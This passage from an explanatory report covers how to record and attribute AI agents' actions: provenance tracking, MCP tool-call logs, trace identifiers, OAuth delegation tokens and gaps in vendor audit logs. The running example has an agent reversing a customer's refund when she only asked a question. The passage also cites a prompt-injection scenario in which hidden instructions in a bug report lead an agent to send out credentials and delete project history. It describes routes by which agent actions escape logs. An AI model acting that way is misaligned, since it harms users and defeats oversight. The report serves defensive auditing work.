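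- A new process inherits the marker from the process that started it.
- A file gets the marker when a marked process writes to it, and keeps the marker if somebody renames it.
- An unmarked process gets the marker when it reads from a marked file.
- When a marked process ends, its parent process gets the marker.

Agent-Warden applies a rule only after the operation succeeds, so a refused read creates no link. Each event also goes to a separate program, which assembles the links into a provenance graph, a diagram showing which processes and files affected which others.

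The paper expresses the spread of markers in one equation. Every process and file has a place in a row of zeros and ones, written $\tau$, where 1 means marked. An event that can pass the marker on has a table $C$, all zeros except for a single 1 in the row of the source and the column of the destination. After the event, the markers are

$$\tau^{(t+1)} = \tau^{(t)} \lor \left(\tau^{(t)} \otimes C^{(t)}\right)$$

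where $\otimes$ is matrix multiplication on true and false values and $\lor$ means "or". The destination ends up marked if it was marked before or if the source was. For the agent, its note and the reporting job, in that order, the row starts as (1, 0, 0). When the agent writes the note it becomes (1, 1, 0), and when the job reads the note it becomes (1, 1, 1). If the job had read the file before the agent wrote to it, the job's entry would have stayed at 0. Nothing in the equation turns a 1 back into a 0, so by these rules the markers can only spread.

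The markers track what the agent may have influenced rather than what it read. For example, no marker changes when the support agent reads the refund worker's log, which is an unmarked file. Teleport's file event shows more directly what the agent read.

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden on a prepared task. An agent started a script, which wrote a file and had another program rename it. An independent monitoring script on the same machine then had the file read. Langfuse, a tool that records model and tool calls from inside the agent's application, didn't connect that read to the agent. Agent-Warden connected it in all 120 runs, across two types of processor and two ways of storing the markers. Because the researchers knew in advance which links to expect, the result shows that the software follows its rules, but not how useful the graph would be for an agent doing unscripted work.

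To measure how much time Agent-Warden adds, the researchers repeated a cycle of program launches, reads, writes and renames 1,000 times per round, for 90 rounds. On the ARM processor, Agent-Warden added 3.5% to the running time with either storage method. On the x86 processor, it added 0.2% or 1.1%, depending on the method, but the timings varied by more than that from round to round, so the true slowdown could be close to zero. The cycle imitates an agent's bursts of activity but includes no calls to a model.

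Agent-Warden doesn't read prompts or infer intent, and a link in its graph doesn't prove that data moved. A parent process gets the marker even if it uses none of its child's output. On a busy server, a single shared file could pass the marker to many unrelated processes, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

The system also doesn't yet follow data through network connections or through files that a program maps directly into its memory. The kernel keeps the file markers only in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts or when the kernel discards its in-memory record of a file to free space. If the server restarted between the agent's note and the nightly report, Agent-Warden would not link the report to the agent.

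## How are API requests and tool calls recorded?

When an AI support agent reverses a refund, an organisation can record the action at two levels. It can log the HTTP request that reached the payments service, including the method, address, headers, body and returned status code. It can also log the tool call that caused the request, including the tool's name, arguments and result.

If the agent runs a script that calls the payments API directly, a network proxy can record only the HTTP request. But many agents reach APIs through MCP, an open protocol for offering tools to agents. Suppose the shop runs a tool server, a program that offers agents a tool named `reverse_refund` and calls the payments API whenever an agent uses it. The reversal then uses two network connections, one from the agent to the tool server and one from the tool server to the payments service. The shop can put a proxy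 on either or both.

### A tool call passes through a proxy

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), part of the 28 July release, requires the agent's software to send each message as a separate HTTP POST to a single address. The request for Dana's order could look like this, with invented values.

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer [token]
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
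Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: reverse_refund

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "reverse_refund",
    "arguments": {"order_id": 4471, "reason": "duplicate refund"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "support-agent", "version": "3.2"},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
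      "traceparent": "00-7d3e91c0a45f4b6e8c2d10f7b3a9e654-5c1b0e7fa2d94836-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The body is in JSON-RPC, a format for calling functions on another machine. `arguments` holds the values the model supplied, and `id` lets the agent's software match the reply to the request. `_meta` holds information about the request, including an optional trace identifier, `traceparent`, which can link the request to other logs.

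An ordinary web proxy that logs only the method and address would write the same line, `POST /mcp`, for every tool the agent used. A Model Context Protocol proposal introduced the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers so that proxies would not have to parse the request body to find the useful details. A tool server can now also mark arguments to be copied into headers. If the shop marked `order_id`, the request would gain a header containing 4471. The server can mark text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, but not decimal numbers. The specification advises against marking passwords or personal data, because every intermediary can read the headers.

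A proxy that logs only headers can record the wrong tool call, because the tool server acts on the body and the two may not match. For example, a faulty or malicious client could put `get_refund` in the header and `reverse_refund` in the body. The current specification requires the tool server to reject such a request, but older versions of the protocol have no such rule. The specification therefore directs proxies that enforce policy through these headers to reject requests made under older versions. For the same reason, a log of headers alone is less reliable for those requests.

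The tool server's reply goes back through the proxy.

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "Refund 88131 on order 4471 reversed."}
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

If the payments service had refused the reversal, the reply would have had the same form, with an explanation in the text and `isError` set to true. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) treats a failed API request as an ordinary result so that the model can read the explanation and try again. It reserves JSON-RPC errors for problems such as an unknown tool or a malformed request. The HTTP status would normally still be 200, so if the log's success field were based on HTTP status, the failed reversal would be recorded as a success.

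One reversal can also produce two calls in the log. The tool server may respond to the first call by requesting more information, such as a confirmation. The agent's software then repeats the call with the answer attached and a new `id`. A proxy that records both calls in full will capture this answer, which may be its only sign that somebody approved the reversal. The answer shows that the agent's software sent "accept", but it doesn't show whether Dana clicked anything.

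A broken connection can produce a second call too. According to Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026), a broken connection loses the reply, and the agent's software has to send the request again under a new `id`. The tool server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation, but it may already have sent the reversal to the payments service. Two otherwise identical calls in the log could then mean one reversal or two, so the reviewer would have to check the payments service's ledger.

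### The tool call and the API request compared

When the tool server receives the call, it makes its own request to the payments API.

```http
POST /v1/refunds/88131/reversals HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example
Authorization: Bearer [the tool server's token]
traceparent: 00-7d3e91c0a45f4b6e8c2d10f7b3a9e654-b82f6a14c9035ed7-01

{"amount": "39.00", "currency": "EUR"}
```

The agent specified the order but not the refund, and the tool server selected refund 88131. The two records therefore describe different parts of the same action.

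| | Tool call | Request to the payments API |
|---|---|---|
| Action | the tool's name, `reverse_refund` | the method and address |
| Values | order 4471 and the reason "duplicate refund" | refund 88131, the amount and the currency |
| Account | the one behind the agent's token | the tool server's |
| Outcome | the text returned to the model and an error flag | the payments service's status code and reply |

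The tool call shows a reviewer what the model requested and what information it received about the result, while the API request shows the instruction sent to the payments service. If a bug had made the tool server choose the wrong refund, the tool call could still look correct.

The name `support-agent` in the tool call is weak evidence of who made the call. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) explains that the agent's software supplies this name and that the protocol doesn't verify it. The token in the `Authorization` header identifies the account more reliably, but connecting that account to Dana takes further work.

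The tool's name can also mislead, because names need to be unique only within one tool server. A log that covers several servers should therefore identify the server too. The model reads each tool's description when it decides what to call, and the server's operator writes that description and can change it later. If the description of `reverse_refund` had told agents to use it whenever they found a duplicate, that would help explain why an agent moved money after Dana had only asked a question. A reviewer could find this out only if somebody had kept the description from that day.

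Tool results can be just as important. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, describes a hypothetical developer who asks an agent to summarise bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows, sending the developer's credentials to an outsider and deleting the project's history. The logs contain only "a sequence of seemingly legitimate tool invocations". If they also contained what each tool returned, a reviewer could find the hidden instructions in the result that preceded the theft.

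### What documented proxies log

Vendors differ in how much of a call they keep. The published log fields for Cloudflare's MCP portal, which forwards agents' requests to tool servers, include the JSON-RPC method, the tool server's identifier and address, the server's response time in milliseconds, and any error message. When a request reads a resource, such as a file offered by the server, the log also includes the resource's address.

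Aembit's *Workload Event reference* describes a common structure for events from the company's agent proxy and MCP gateway. Every event has fields for the workload, the network connection and the outcome, plus others that depend on the protocol. A reviewer can use the common fields to search MCP calls and other traffic together.

Docker deliberately leaves prompts, agent output and parameter values out of its records of agents' activity, though the records may include parameter names, according to its *Audit record reference*. A record of Dana's reversal might therefore include the words `order_id` and `reason`, but not 4471 or "duplicate refund". This keeps customer data out of the log, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the record which order the agent had changed.

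When somebody declines an MCP request, Docker stores a SHA-256 digest of it, a short code calculated from the request's contents. The digest shows that the declined request was the one Docker had held for approval. A reviewer with a copy of the request from elsewhere could check it against the digest, but can't recover the request from the digest alone. Docker also uses separate record types for decisions about network access and decisions about HTTP requests. Operators should check which type their setup produces, because a record of access to a host contains much less information than a record of a particular request.

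### What an MCP proxy misses

Like local file reads, a coding agent's calls to its built-in tools don't cross the network, so an MCP proxy can't record them. MCP also lets the agent's software start a tool server as a local program and communicate with it through standard input and output, the usual channels for passing text between programs, so these messages don't cross the network either. If the shop ran its refund tool this way, a proxy in front of the payments API could still record the reversal, but not the tool call that led to it.

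The proxy also can't record what a remote tool server does after it receives a call. The server might send one API request, send several, or answer from a stored copy without contacting the payments service. So if the server returns the text "Refund 88131 on order 4471 reversed", that doesn't prove the payments service reversed the refund. If the shop runs the server, it can put a second proxy between the server and the payments service to record those requests. If another company runs the server, the shop depends on the records that company keeps and will share.

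The tool server's own software can fill part of this gap if someone adds logging to it. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, claims that MCP servers have no built-in way to observe them. The protocol has a feature for sending log messages from the server to the agent's software, but the July 2026 version deprecates it in favor of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data.

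### The fields of one event schema

PostHog, a product-analytics company, makes software that runs inside the tool server. Its *Event and property reference* defines a detailed schema for tool calls. For each `tools/call` request, the server sends an event named `$mcp_tool_call`. The values below are invented for Dana's order.

| Field | Content | Value for the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| `$mcp_tool_name` | the tool | `reverse_refund` |
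| `$mcp_tool_description` | the tool's description | "Reverse a duplicate refund" |
| `$mcp_parameters` | the arguments | order 4471, "duplicate refund" |
| `$mcp_response` | the result | "Refund 88131 on order 4471 reversed." |
| `$mcp_duration_ms` | time taken, in milliseconds | 412 |
| `$mcp_is_error` | whether the call failed | false |
| `$mcp_error_type`, `$mcp_error_message` | details of a failure | absent |
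| `$mcp_intent`, `$mcp_intent_source` | optionally, the purpose of the call and where that statement came from | "Correct a double refund" |
| `$mcp_llm_model`, `$mcp_llm_model_source` | optionally, the model and where its name came from | the model's name |

The schema stores the tool's description with every call, so the earlier wording is kept if the description later changes. The intent field could save a reviewer a lot of time, but someone who read just "Correct a double refund" would not learn that Dana had only asked for an explanation. If the model wrote that statement, the doubts about models' accounts of their own work also apply to it.

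The event recorded can also depend on the programming language. In most versions of PostHog's software, a call that pauses to ask for more information produces a `$mcp_tool_call` event, but the Go and Rust versions use a different event. Analysts must account for this difference when counting calls across several tool servers.

### Records from the agent's own software

OpenTelemetry has naming conventions for the fields an agent's software uses to record its exchanges with the model. Its basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation, such as a model request or a tool run.

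OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. In its example, the software requests `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` responds. A company may request a general name for months while the provider changes the version behind it, so only the response field shows which version produced the decision to reverse the refund. Other fields hold a conversation identifier, the model's settings, the amount of text processed and the reason the model stopped.

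But the fields for the prompt, the system instructions and the model's output are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. Under the default settings, the agent's log could record that a model answered at 09:14 but not what Dana asked. The conventions also recommend leaving out tool definitions by default because they can be large. An operator who wants to compare a request with the actions that followed has to turn on prompt recording in advance and then protect the recorded contents.

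The conventions also cover an agent's planning steps and tool runs, including operations that never leave the machine. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure company, points out that the spans recording these operations appear only if the agent's software produces them, and that they don't expose a model's private reasoning. If the operator records the model's output, the spans can contain any reasons the model writes there.

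Field names may still change because OpenTelemetry marks these conventions as in development. It also tells software built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old fields by default. Two agents in the same company could therefore record the same information under different names, and a search for one name would miss the other agent's records.

Some coding agents, including Claude Code, let an operator write a hook, a small program that the agent's software runs before or after a tool call. The hook receives the tool's name and arguments and can log them, even for built-in tools that produce no network traffic. But hooks run on the agent's machine, and anyone who can change their configuration can switch them off.

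*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes a similar pattern for developers who build their own agents. One piece of logging code attaches to every chosen function and writes an entry before the function runs, after it finishes, and if it fails. Yu argues that current agent frameworks log inconsistently because each part of the program has its own logging code. The pattern aims to record why an agent acted as well as what it did, but the first entry in the sample code contains only the time, the session, the function's name and the phase. The error entry leaves the session at a default value, so a developer who copied the code unchanged would have trouble connecting a failure to the task in which it happened.

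Model providers also keep records. OpenAI and Anthropic offer business customers compliance interfaces that let their security or compliance software retrieve records of how staff used the provider's products. The agent can't edit these records because they are stored outside its machine. What they cover depends on the product and the contract, so the shop would have to check whether they include an agent it built itself. A provider also receives only what passes through its model, so its records could include Dana's question, the request to call `reverse_refund` and the text that came back, but not the tool server's request to the payments service.

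### Joining the records with a trace identifier

The reviewer may now have Dana's question in one log, the tool call in another and the API request in a third, and can match them using the `traceparent` value. Its longest part, which begins `7d3e91c0`, identifies the whole task, and the shorter part after it identifies one step. For order 4471, the identifier could be passed along like this.

1. When Dana sends her question, the agent's software creates a trace identifier and stores it with the span that contains the prompt.
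2. When the model asks for `reverse_refund`, the software writes the same identifier into the `_meta` part of the tool call.
3. The MCP proxy copies the identifier into its event and passes the call on.
4. The tool server reads the identifier and puts it in a header of its request to the payments API.
5. A second proxy, in front of the payments API, records the header.

A search for the identifier then finds Dana's question, the model's version, the tool call and the refund that the tool server chose.

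Each program has to pass the identifier on, and older software may not. According to *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, part of the documentation for the agent framework Strands Agents, version 1 of the official MCP library for Python needed changes to its private code before a tool server could join a trace, while version 2 passes the identifier on automatically. Because the identifier is in the body of an MCP message, a proxy that reads only headers will miss it. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, notes that this placement lets the same method work for local tool servers, which have no HTTP headers.

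The refunds query will probably be missing from the trace because PostgreSQL's messages have no field for a trace identifier. The agent's software could add one to the SQL as a comment. Otherwise, the reviewer has to match the query to the trace by its user and time.

A missing identifier causes the same problem for tool calls. The JSON-RPC `id` can't replace it because a client may reuse an `id` after receiving the reply, so unrelated calls may share one. Earlier versions of MCP let the server assign a session identifier, which a proxy could use to group calls, but the July 2026 version removed it. Cloudflare's log has a field for that identifier, but newer clients no longer need to send it. Grouping calls by network connection doesn't work either, because the current specification lets the agent's software mix requests from unrelated tasks on one connection.

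The reviewer has only times, accounts, tool names and arguments. These may be enough for order 4471, because the order number appears in the arguments. But twenty copies of the support agent might share an account, and two of them might reverse refunds in the same second. If the log leaves out the arguments, as Docker's does, the reviewer can't tell which reversal followed Dana's question.

Some services provide a partial substitute. AWS records calls to tools on its own MCP server in CloudTrail, its audit log. When an agent connects through the OAuth login system, its API calls also carry an identifier for the sign-in session. This links a call to a login but not to a particular task, because an agent can do many tasks under one login.

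A matching trace identifier doesn't prove that two records belong together, because the agent's software writes the identifier. A faulty or compromised agent could attach the identifier from somebody else's task to its own tool call, so a careful reviewer would also check that the times, accounts and arguments agree.

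## Can the log show who acted and on whose behalf?

A reviewer can use a trace identifier to connect the reversed refund to Dana's question, provided every program in between passed the identifier on. The login behind each request can also help identify the people involved, but how much it shows depends on which account the agent uses.

| Account the agent uses | Name in the log of the reversal | What the reviewer still can't tell |
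|---|---|---|
| One it shares with other programs | `shop-backend` | which program acted, and for whom |
| Dana's own | `dana` | whether Dana or the agent acted |
| Its own | `support-agent-07` | whose question it was working on |
| Its own, with a record that it acts for Dana | both names | whether Dana wanted the reversal |

### Shared and borrowed accounts

Programs often log in through a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. The payments service can log only the account name `shop-backend`, whichever program used it, as with the shared database account `refunds_reader`. Credential injection can have the same effect. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns that one shared credential behind a proxy makes every agent look identical in the logs. Separate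 logins to the proxy, as with Teleport, keep the agents distinguishable in the proxy's own log.

If the agent uses Dana's account, the log attributes the reversal to Dana, though she neither made nor requested it. According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), people now commonly give agents their personal or company credentials, and many agents on personal computers run under the user's account. NIST objects that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they can't credibly deny it. Dana can't prove that the agent reversed the refund, and an employee who made a fraudulent reversal by hand could blame the agent.

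Saxe, Lombardo and colleagues (2025) want to replace this kind of impersonation with delegated authority. The agent would prove that it may act for a user while remaining identifiable as separate from that user.

### An identity for each agent

Thakker would give every agent its own identity and decide case by case whether its requests should also carry a person's identity. An agent that sorts the whole company's support tickets works for the business, so it uses only its own identity. An agent that does a task for one person sends that person's identity along with its own. It can do only what both are allowed to do, and the logs show both names. The shop's agent was answering Dana, so by this rule its requests should also carry her identity.

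A name in a log is only as reliable as the login behind it. NIST notes that a fixed API key doesn't prove identity, because anybody who obtains the key can use it. A short-lived certificate like Teleport's is better evidence, because the agent must prove that it holds the matching private key. SPIFFE, a framework for giving cryptographic identities to running programs, applies the same idea across a company's systems. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an extension for access tokens, makes the sender prove that it holds a particular key, so a copied token is useless without that key.

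None of this helps if an attacker controls the agent. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade site, describes scenarios from government guidance in which compromised agents approve payments or alter contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs. The actions would be logged under the right agent, so the reviewer would have to detect the attack from what the agent read and did.

Reviewers also need to be able to tell which agent a name refers to months later. If the shop runs twenty copies of its agent and deletes each one after its task, somebody needs to keep a register of which copy was `support-agent-07`, what software version it ran, and who was in charge of it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask whether the data that make up an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Either would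 work for a reviewer as long as the register is kept after the agent is deleted.

### A token that names two parties

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to a service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes an extension that can identify both the requester and the agent in the same token. For Dana's order, it could work like this.

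1. Dana signs in to the support console. The shop's authorization server, which issues tokens, gives the console a token in her name.
2. The console passes this token to the agent along with her question. The agent already has a token of its own.
3. The agent sends both to the authorization server, Dana's as the subject token and its own as the actor token, and asks for access to the refund tool.
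4. The server checks the tokens and whether the agent may act for Dana. It then issues a new token.
5. The agent attaches the new token to its `reverse_refund` call.

Decoded, the new token could contain the following, with invented values.

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://refund-tools.shop.example",
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "support-agent-07"
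  },
  "client_id": "support-agent",
  "scope": "refunds:read refunds:reverse",
  "iat": 1791191670,
  "exp": 1791191970,
  "jti": "a91f-4c07"
}
```

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) distinguishes the three names. `sub` is the party whose authority the token carries, here Dana. The `sub` inside `act` is the party using that authority. `client_id` identifies the software's registration with the authorization server. All twenty copies of the agent might share one registration, so `client_id` can't replace the name inside `act`. The remaining fields show who issued the token (`iss`), which server should accept it (`aud`), what it permits (`scope`), and that it expires five minutes after issue. The authorization server signs the token, so the tool server can detect any change to it.

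A proxy or tool server that checks the token can then write an entry like this.

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:31.08Z",
  "event": "tools/call",
  "tool": "reverse_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": 4471, "reason": "duplicate refund"},
  "on_behalf_of": "dana@shop.example",
  "actor": "support-agent-07",
  "token_id": "a91f-4c07",
  "trace_id": "7d3e91c0a45f4b6e8c2d10f7b3a9e654",
  "is_error": false
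}
```

The entry records the token's identifier rather than the token itself, because anyone who could read the log might otherwise use the token until it expired. NIST lists logs among the places where people leave credentials unprotected.

RFC 8693 doesn't guarantee that a token names both Dana and the agent, because it also covers impersonation, in which the new token names Dana and has no `act` claim. A log based on that token is no better at showing who acted than one based on her password. An operator can check which form a product uses by decoding one of its tokens and looking for `act`.

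Even with both names, the entry shows only that the agent used authority Dana delegated. If her job allows her to reverse refunds, a token for "refunds" can let the agent reverse them too, whatever she typed. A token limited to `refunds:read` should have made the tool server reject the call. NIST mentions a newer specification, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows finer permissions than these scopes. The shop could use it to limit a token to one order, but a program would still have to infer from Dana's question that she wanted an explanation, not a change.

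Dana's name may also stop at the tool server, which uses its own token for the payments API. Passing her name on would require another token exchange, and the payments service would have to accept the resulting token. If another company runs that service, the reviewer may have to rely on the trace identifier.

### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the support agent passes the reversal to a separate payments agent. The support agent could forward its own token, but Thakker warns that the token could then be stolen at every hop. The wrong agent would also appear in the log. With another token exchange instead, the payments agent gets a token with one `act` claim inside another (other fields omitted).

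```json
{
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "scope": "refunds:reverse",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent-02",
    "act": {
      "sub": "support-agent-07"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer actor makes the call, and the inner actor is the one that passed on the work. If the tool server logs only the last token, the reviewer has to rely on what the authorization server included in it.

| Contents of the last token | Names in the log | Names lost |
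|---|---|---|
| Dana and both actors | Dana, payments agent, support agent | none |
| Dana and the current actor | Dana, payments agent | support agent |
| Dana, with no `act` claim | Dana | both agents |
| The payments agent's own login | payments agent | Dana, support agent |

Losing the support agent's name matters here because that agent decided to reverse the refund. The reviewer would see only a payments agent acting for Dana and might search that agent's prompt for a mistake the support agent had made.

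A token with all three names still leaves out what the agents told each other. If the support agent wrote "Dana wants the duplicate reversed" when Dana hadn't asked for that, the payments agent may have correctly followed a false instruction. The last token also doesn't show what permissions the support agent had. If the support agent's token allowed only reading, the permission to reverse refunds was added during the handover, which would point to a fault in the authorization server's rules. A reviewer can check this only if somebody kept a record of the earlier token. The authorization server is a good place to keep one, since it receives the old tokens and issues the new one at every exchange.

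RFC 8693 permits the nested list but treats earlier actors as information only, so servers aren't meant to base access decisions on them. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or checking the chain. The paper proposes six sets of rules, under which a chain would be either "declared" or "verified" and would disclose all the actors, some of them, or only the current one. It offers different levels of disclosure partly because a full list helps an auditor but also reveals to every recipient how a company's internal systems fit together.

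McGuinness addresses a related problem, which is that different types of OAuth token have no consistent way to represent an actor. The proposal includes a label for the type of actor, so reviewers could tell an agent from a person in a log without relying on names. Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after about six months unless renewed or replaced. A company that buys products from several vendors therefore can't assume that a chain will stay intact when it passes from one vendor's product to another's.

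### Who authenticated, asked, approved and is responsible

Asking who did something involves at least four separate questions when an agent acted, though people often treat them as one. When a log entry contains the answer to one of them, readers can easily mistake it for the answer to another.

| Question | Where to find the answer | Answer for order 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| Who authenticated? | the certificate or token the server checked | `support-agent-07` |
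| Who asked? | the requester in the token, together with the prompt | Dana asked for an explanation, and nobody asked for a reversal |
| Who approved? | a stored confirmation tied to this action | nobody |
| Who is responsible? | no field can settle it | a matter for the shop's managers, or a court |

A reviewer who relied on the token alone would get the second question wrong. The token names Dana as the requester, but the reviewer has to read her prompt to see that she requested something else. Kotz reports that two industry coalitions made a similar point to NIST, asking for logs that clearly separate human intent from agent execution.

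The "accept" in an MCP reply comes from the agent's software, so the record of an approval should also show who accepted, how they logged in, and what the screen showed them. Someone who accepts "Allow refund tool?" has not agreed to the same thing as someone who accepts "Reverse refund 88131 for €39.00?" NIST adds that agents that ask too often train people to click "allow" without reading, so even a perfect record of a click can prove that someone approved the reversal but is little evidence of whether they considered it.

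Responsibility depends on facts outside the log and on rules about how to weigh them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides the parties to an agent's action into the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools. For order 4471, a reviewer might blame the manager who gave a support agent permission to move money, or the developer who wrote the instruction to reverse duplicates into a tool's description. Dana might share the blame if the shop had warned her that the agent acts on whatever it finds. The records can support or weaken each of these arguments, but somebody still has to decide between them.

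The shop can at least decide in advance who is responsible for the agent. Enterprise Security Tech quotes a recommendation that every agent have a human owner who approves what it can do and which systems it can access. A log can include the owner's name, which shows who accepted responsibility for the agent but not whether that person caused a particular mistake.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably trace an agent's important actions to a person, keep them within what that person delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards.

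### The NCCoE's work on agent identity

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. It holds that agents need their own identities, tied to the person or system that operates them, and that existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE are the place to start.

In a draft concept paper that the NCCoE published in February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a project that would link users to the agents that act for them, link each action to the agent that took it, and track where prompts and other input came from. For Dana's order, tracking the input would mean keeping her question. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to handle "on behalf of" requests and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human authorization, but they don't tell companies how to do any of this. The project would cover agents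 inside an organisation but not unknown agents that arrive from elsewhere.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, which shaped the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three co-authors published on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should be distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident trail that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

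These principles are advice, and the NCCoE plans to provide detailed instructions in a practice guide with working examples from its laboratory. In November 2026, its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) Until the guide is published, companies can use the guidelines for protecting access tokens from misuse that NIST (2026) finalised in September.

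## What can be missing from the record, and can it be altered?

Suppose the reviewer of order 4471 finds the refunds query, the file event and the reversal, but no other entries for the support agent. The agent may have done nothing else, or the log may be incomplete because the agent also used a connection outside the proxy, the recorder failed for a minute, somebody configured the recorder to leave out certain details, or somebody later deleted an entry.

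### Actions that never reach the recorder

A proxy's log covers everything an agent does to a target system only if the agent has no other way to reach that system. Surapani and colleagues apply the old security principle of complete mediation to agents. Under this principle, a system checks every attempted access when it happens instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. A proxy can check only the requests it receives.

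Operators close routes around the proxy with credentials and network rules. The agent should hold no credential that the target system accepts, and the target should accept logins only from the proxy. The network should let the agent's machine connect to the proxy but not to the target. Operators need both controls because either can lapse unnoticed, for example when somebody changes a firewall rule for an unrelated program, and the other will still block unrecorded connections.

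An operator can check for routes that bypass the proxy by comparing the target's own list of connections with the proxy's sessions. If the shop's database lists a connection from any address except the proxy's, something has reached it without being recorded. However, closing every other route means that all the agents lose access whenever the proxy fails.

When a company buys a finished agent, the vendor decides much of what the company can record. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, can read, edit and permanently delete files in folders that a user opens to it. It launched on 12 January 2026 and reached business plans on 23 January (Barry, 2026, *Claude Cowork Is a Productivity Test Enterprises May Fail*). Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a security assessment from February 2026, reports that Anthropic said Cowork activity didn't appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance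 API, Anthropic's interface for compliance software. The conversation history existed only on the user's computer. Anthropic advised customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

The university kept Cowork switched off for everyone and called the missing audit coverage its most critical concern. If an employee's agent had deleted a folder of student records, investigators would have had to start with the employee's laptop, and wiping it would have destroyed the history.

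Anthropic has since added Cowork to the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced this as a beta feature, and Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* now describes the Cowork coverage as stable. Companies on the Enterprise plan can retrieve each session's prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results.

Anthropic makes these transcripts on its own servers, from the requests that reach the model. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, those from a user's machine cover the exchange with the model but "not what occurred on the device". If Cowork ran a script that opened a hundred files, the transcript would contain the command and whatever output went back to the model, but not necessarily the names of the files. Several other things are missing too:

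- sessions that ended before the customer turned the Compliance API on
- sessions under an agreement that Anthropic will retain no data
- by default, anything beyond 10,000 bytes in a tool's input or in a text result, though a customer can request up to about 1 MiB
- the system prompt, the definitions of the tools, the model's reasoning text, and images and PDFs.

The tool definitions could matter in a case like Dana's, where a tool's description might have told the agent to reverse duplicate refunds.

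Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes a beta feature that lets a company run its own security sensor inside the virtual machine where Cowork executes code on the user's computer. The sensor doesn't cover sessions in Anthropic's cloud.

### When the recorder works but leaves something out

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's documents and email. According to Microsoft's documentation, each interaction has an audit record whose `AccessedResources` field should list every file Copilot used, the file's sensitivity label, and whether Copilot read or changed it. A company could learn from this field that an employee had used Copilot to read a confidential plan.

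On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving a reference to it in the log. A user could cause this deliberately, but Korman discovered it by accident while testing a feature of his company's product that relied on the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* therefore argues that ordinary use had probably left gaps in many customers' logs.

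Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It also told him it would not notify customers or issue a CVE, the public identifier security teams use to track flaws. According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 22 August 2025) reported an independent test in which the audit record listed the files Copilot had consulted. This was a single test of one version of Copilot, but the result matches what Microsoft says the record should contain. The fix may not have repaired older records, so for events before 18 August 2025, a missing file reference doesn't show that Copilot never opened the file.

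Similarly, Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log some changes to an agent's settings, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged.

It's hard to say how common such gaps are. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, most on agent security, and counted eleven about attacks but only three audits and two papers about operations. An operator can at least test its own logs by having a test account read a known file every night and a program check the next morning that the expected entry exists. It would be sensible to repeat the test after each product update, since the update may stop some actions from being logged.

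### When the recorder loses its storage

A recorder also has to send its events somewhere, and that connection can fail. Teleport lets operators choose what happens then.

| | Synchronous recording | Asynchronous recording |
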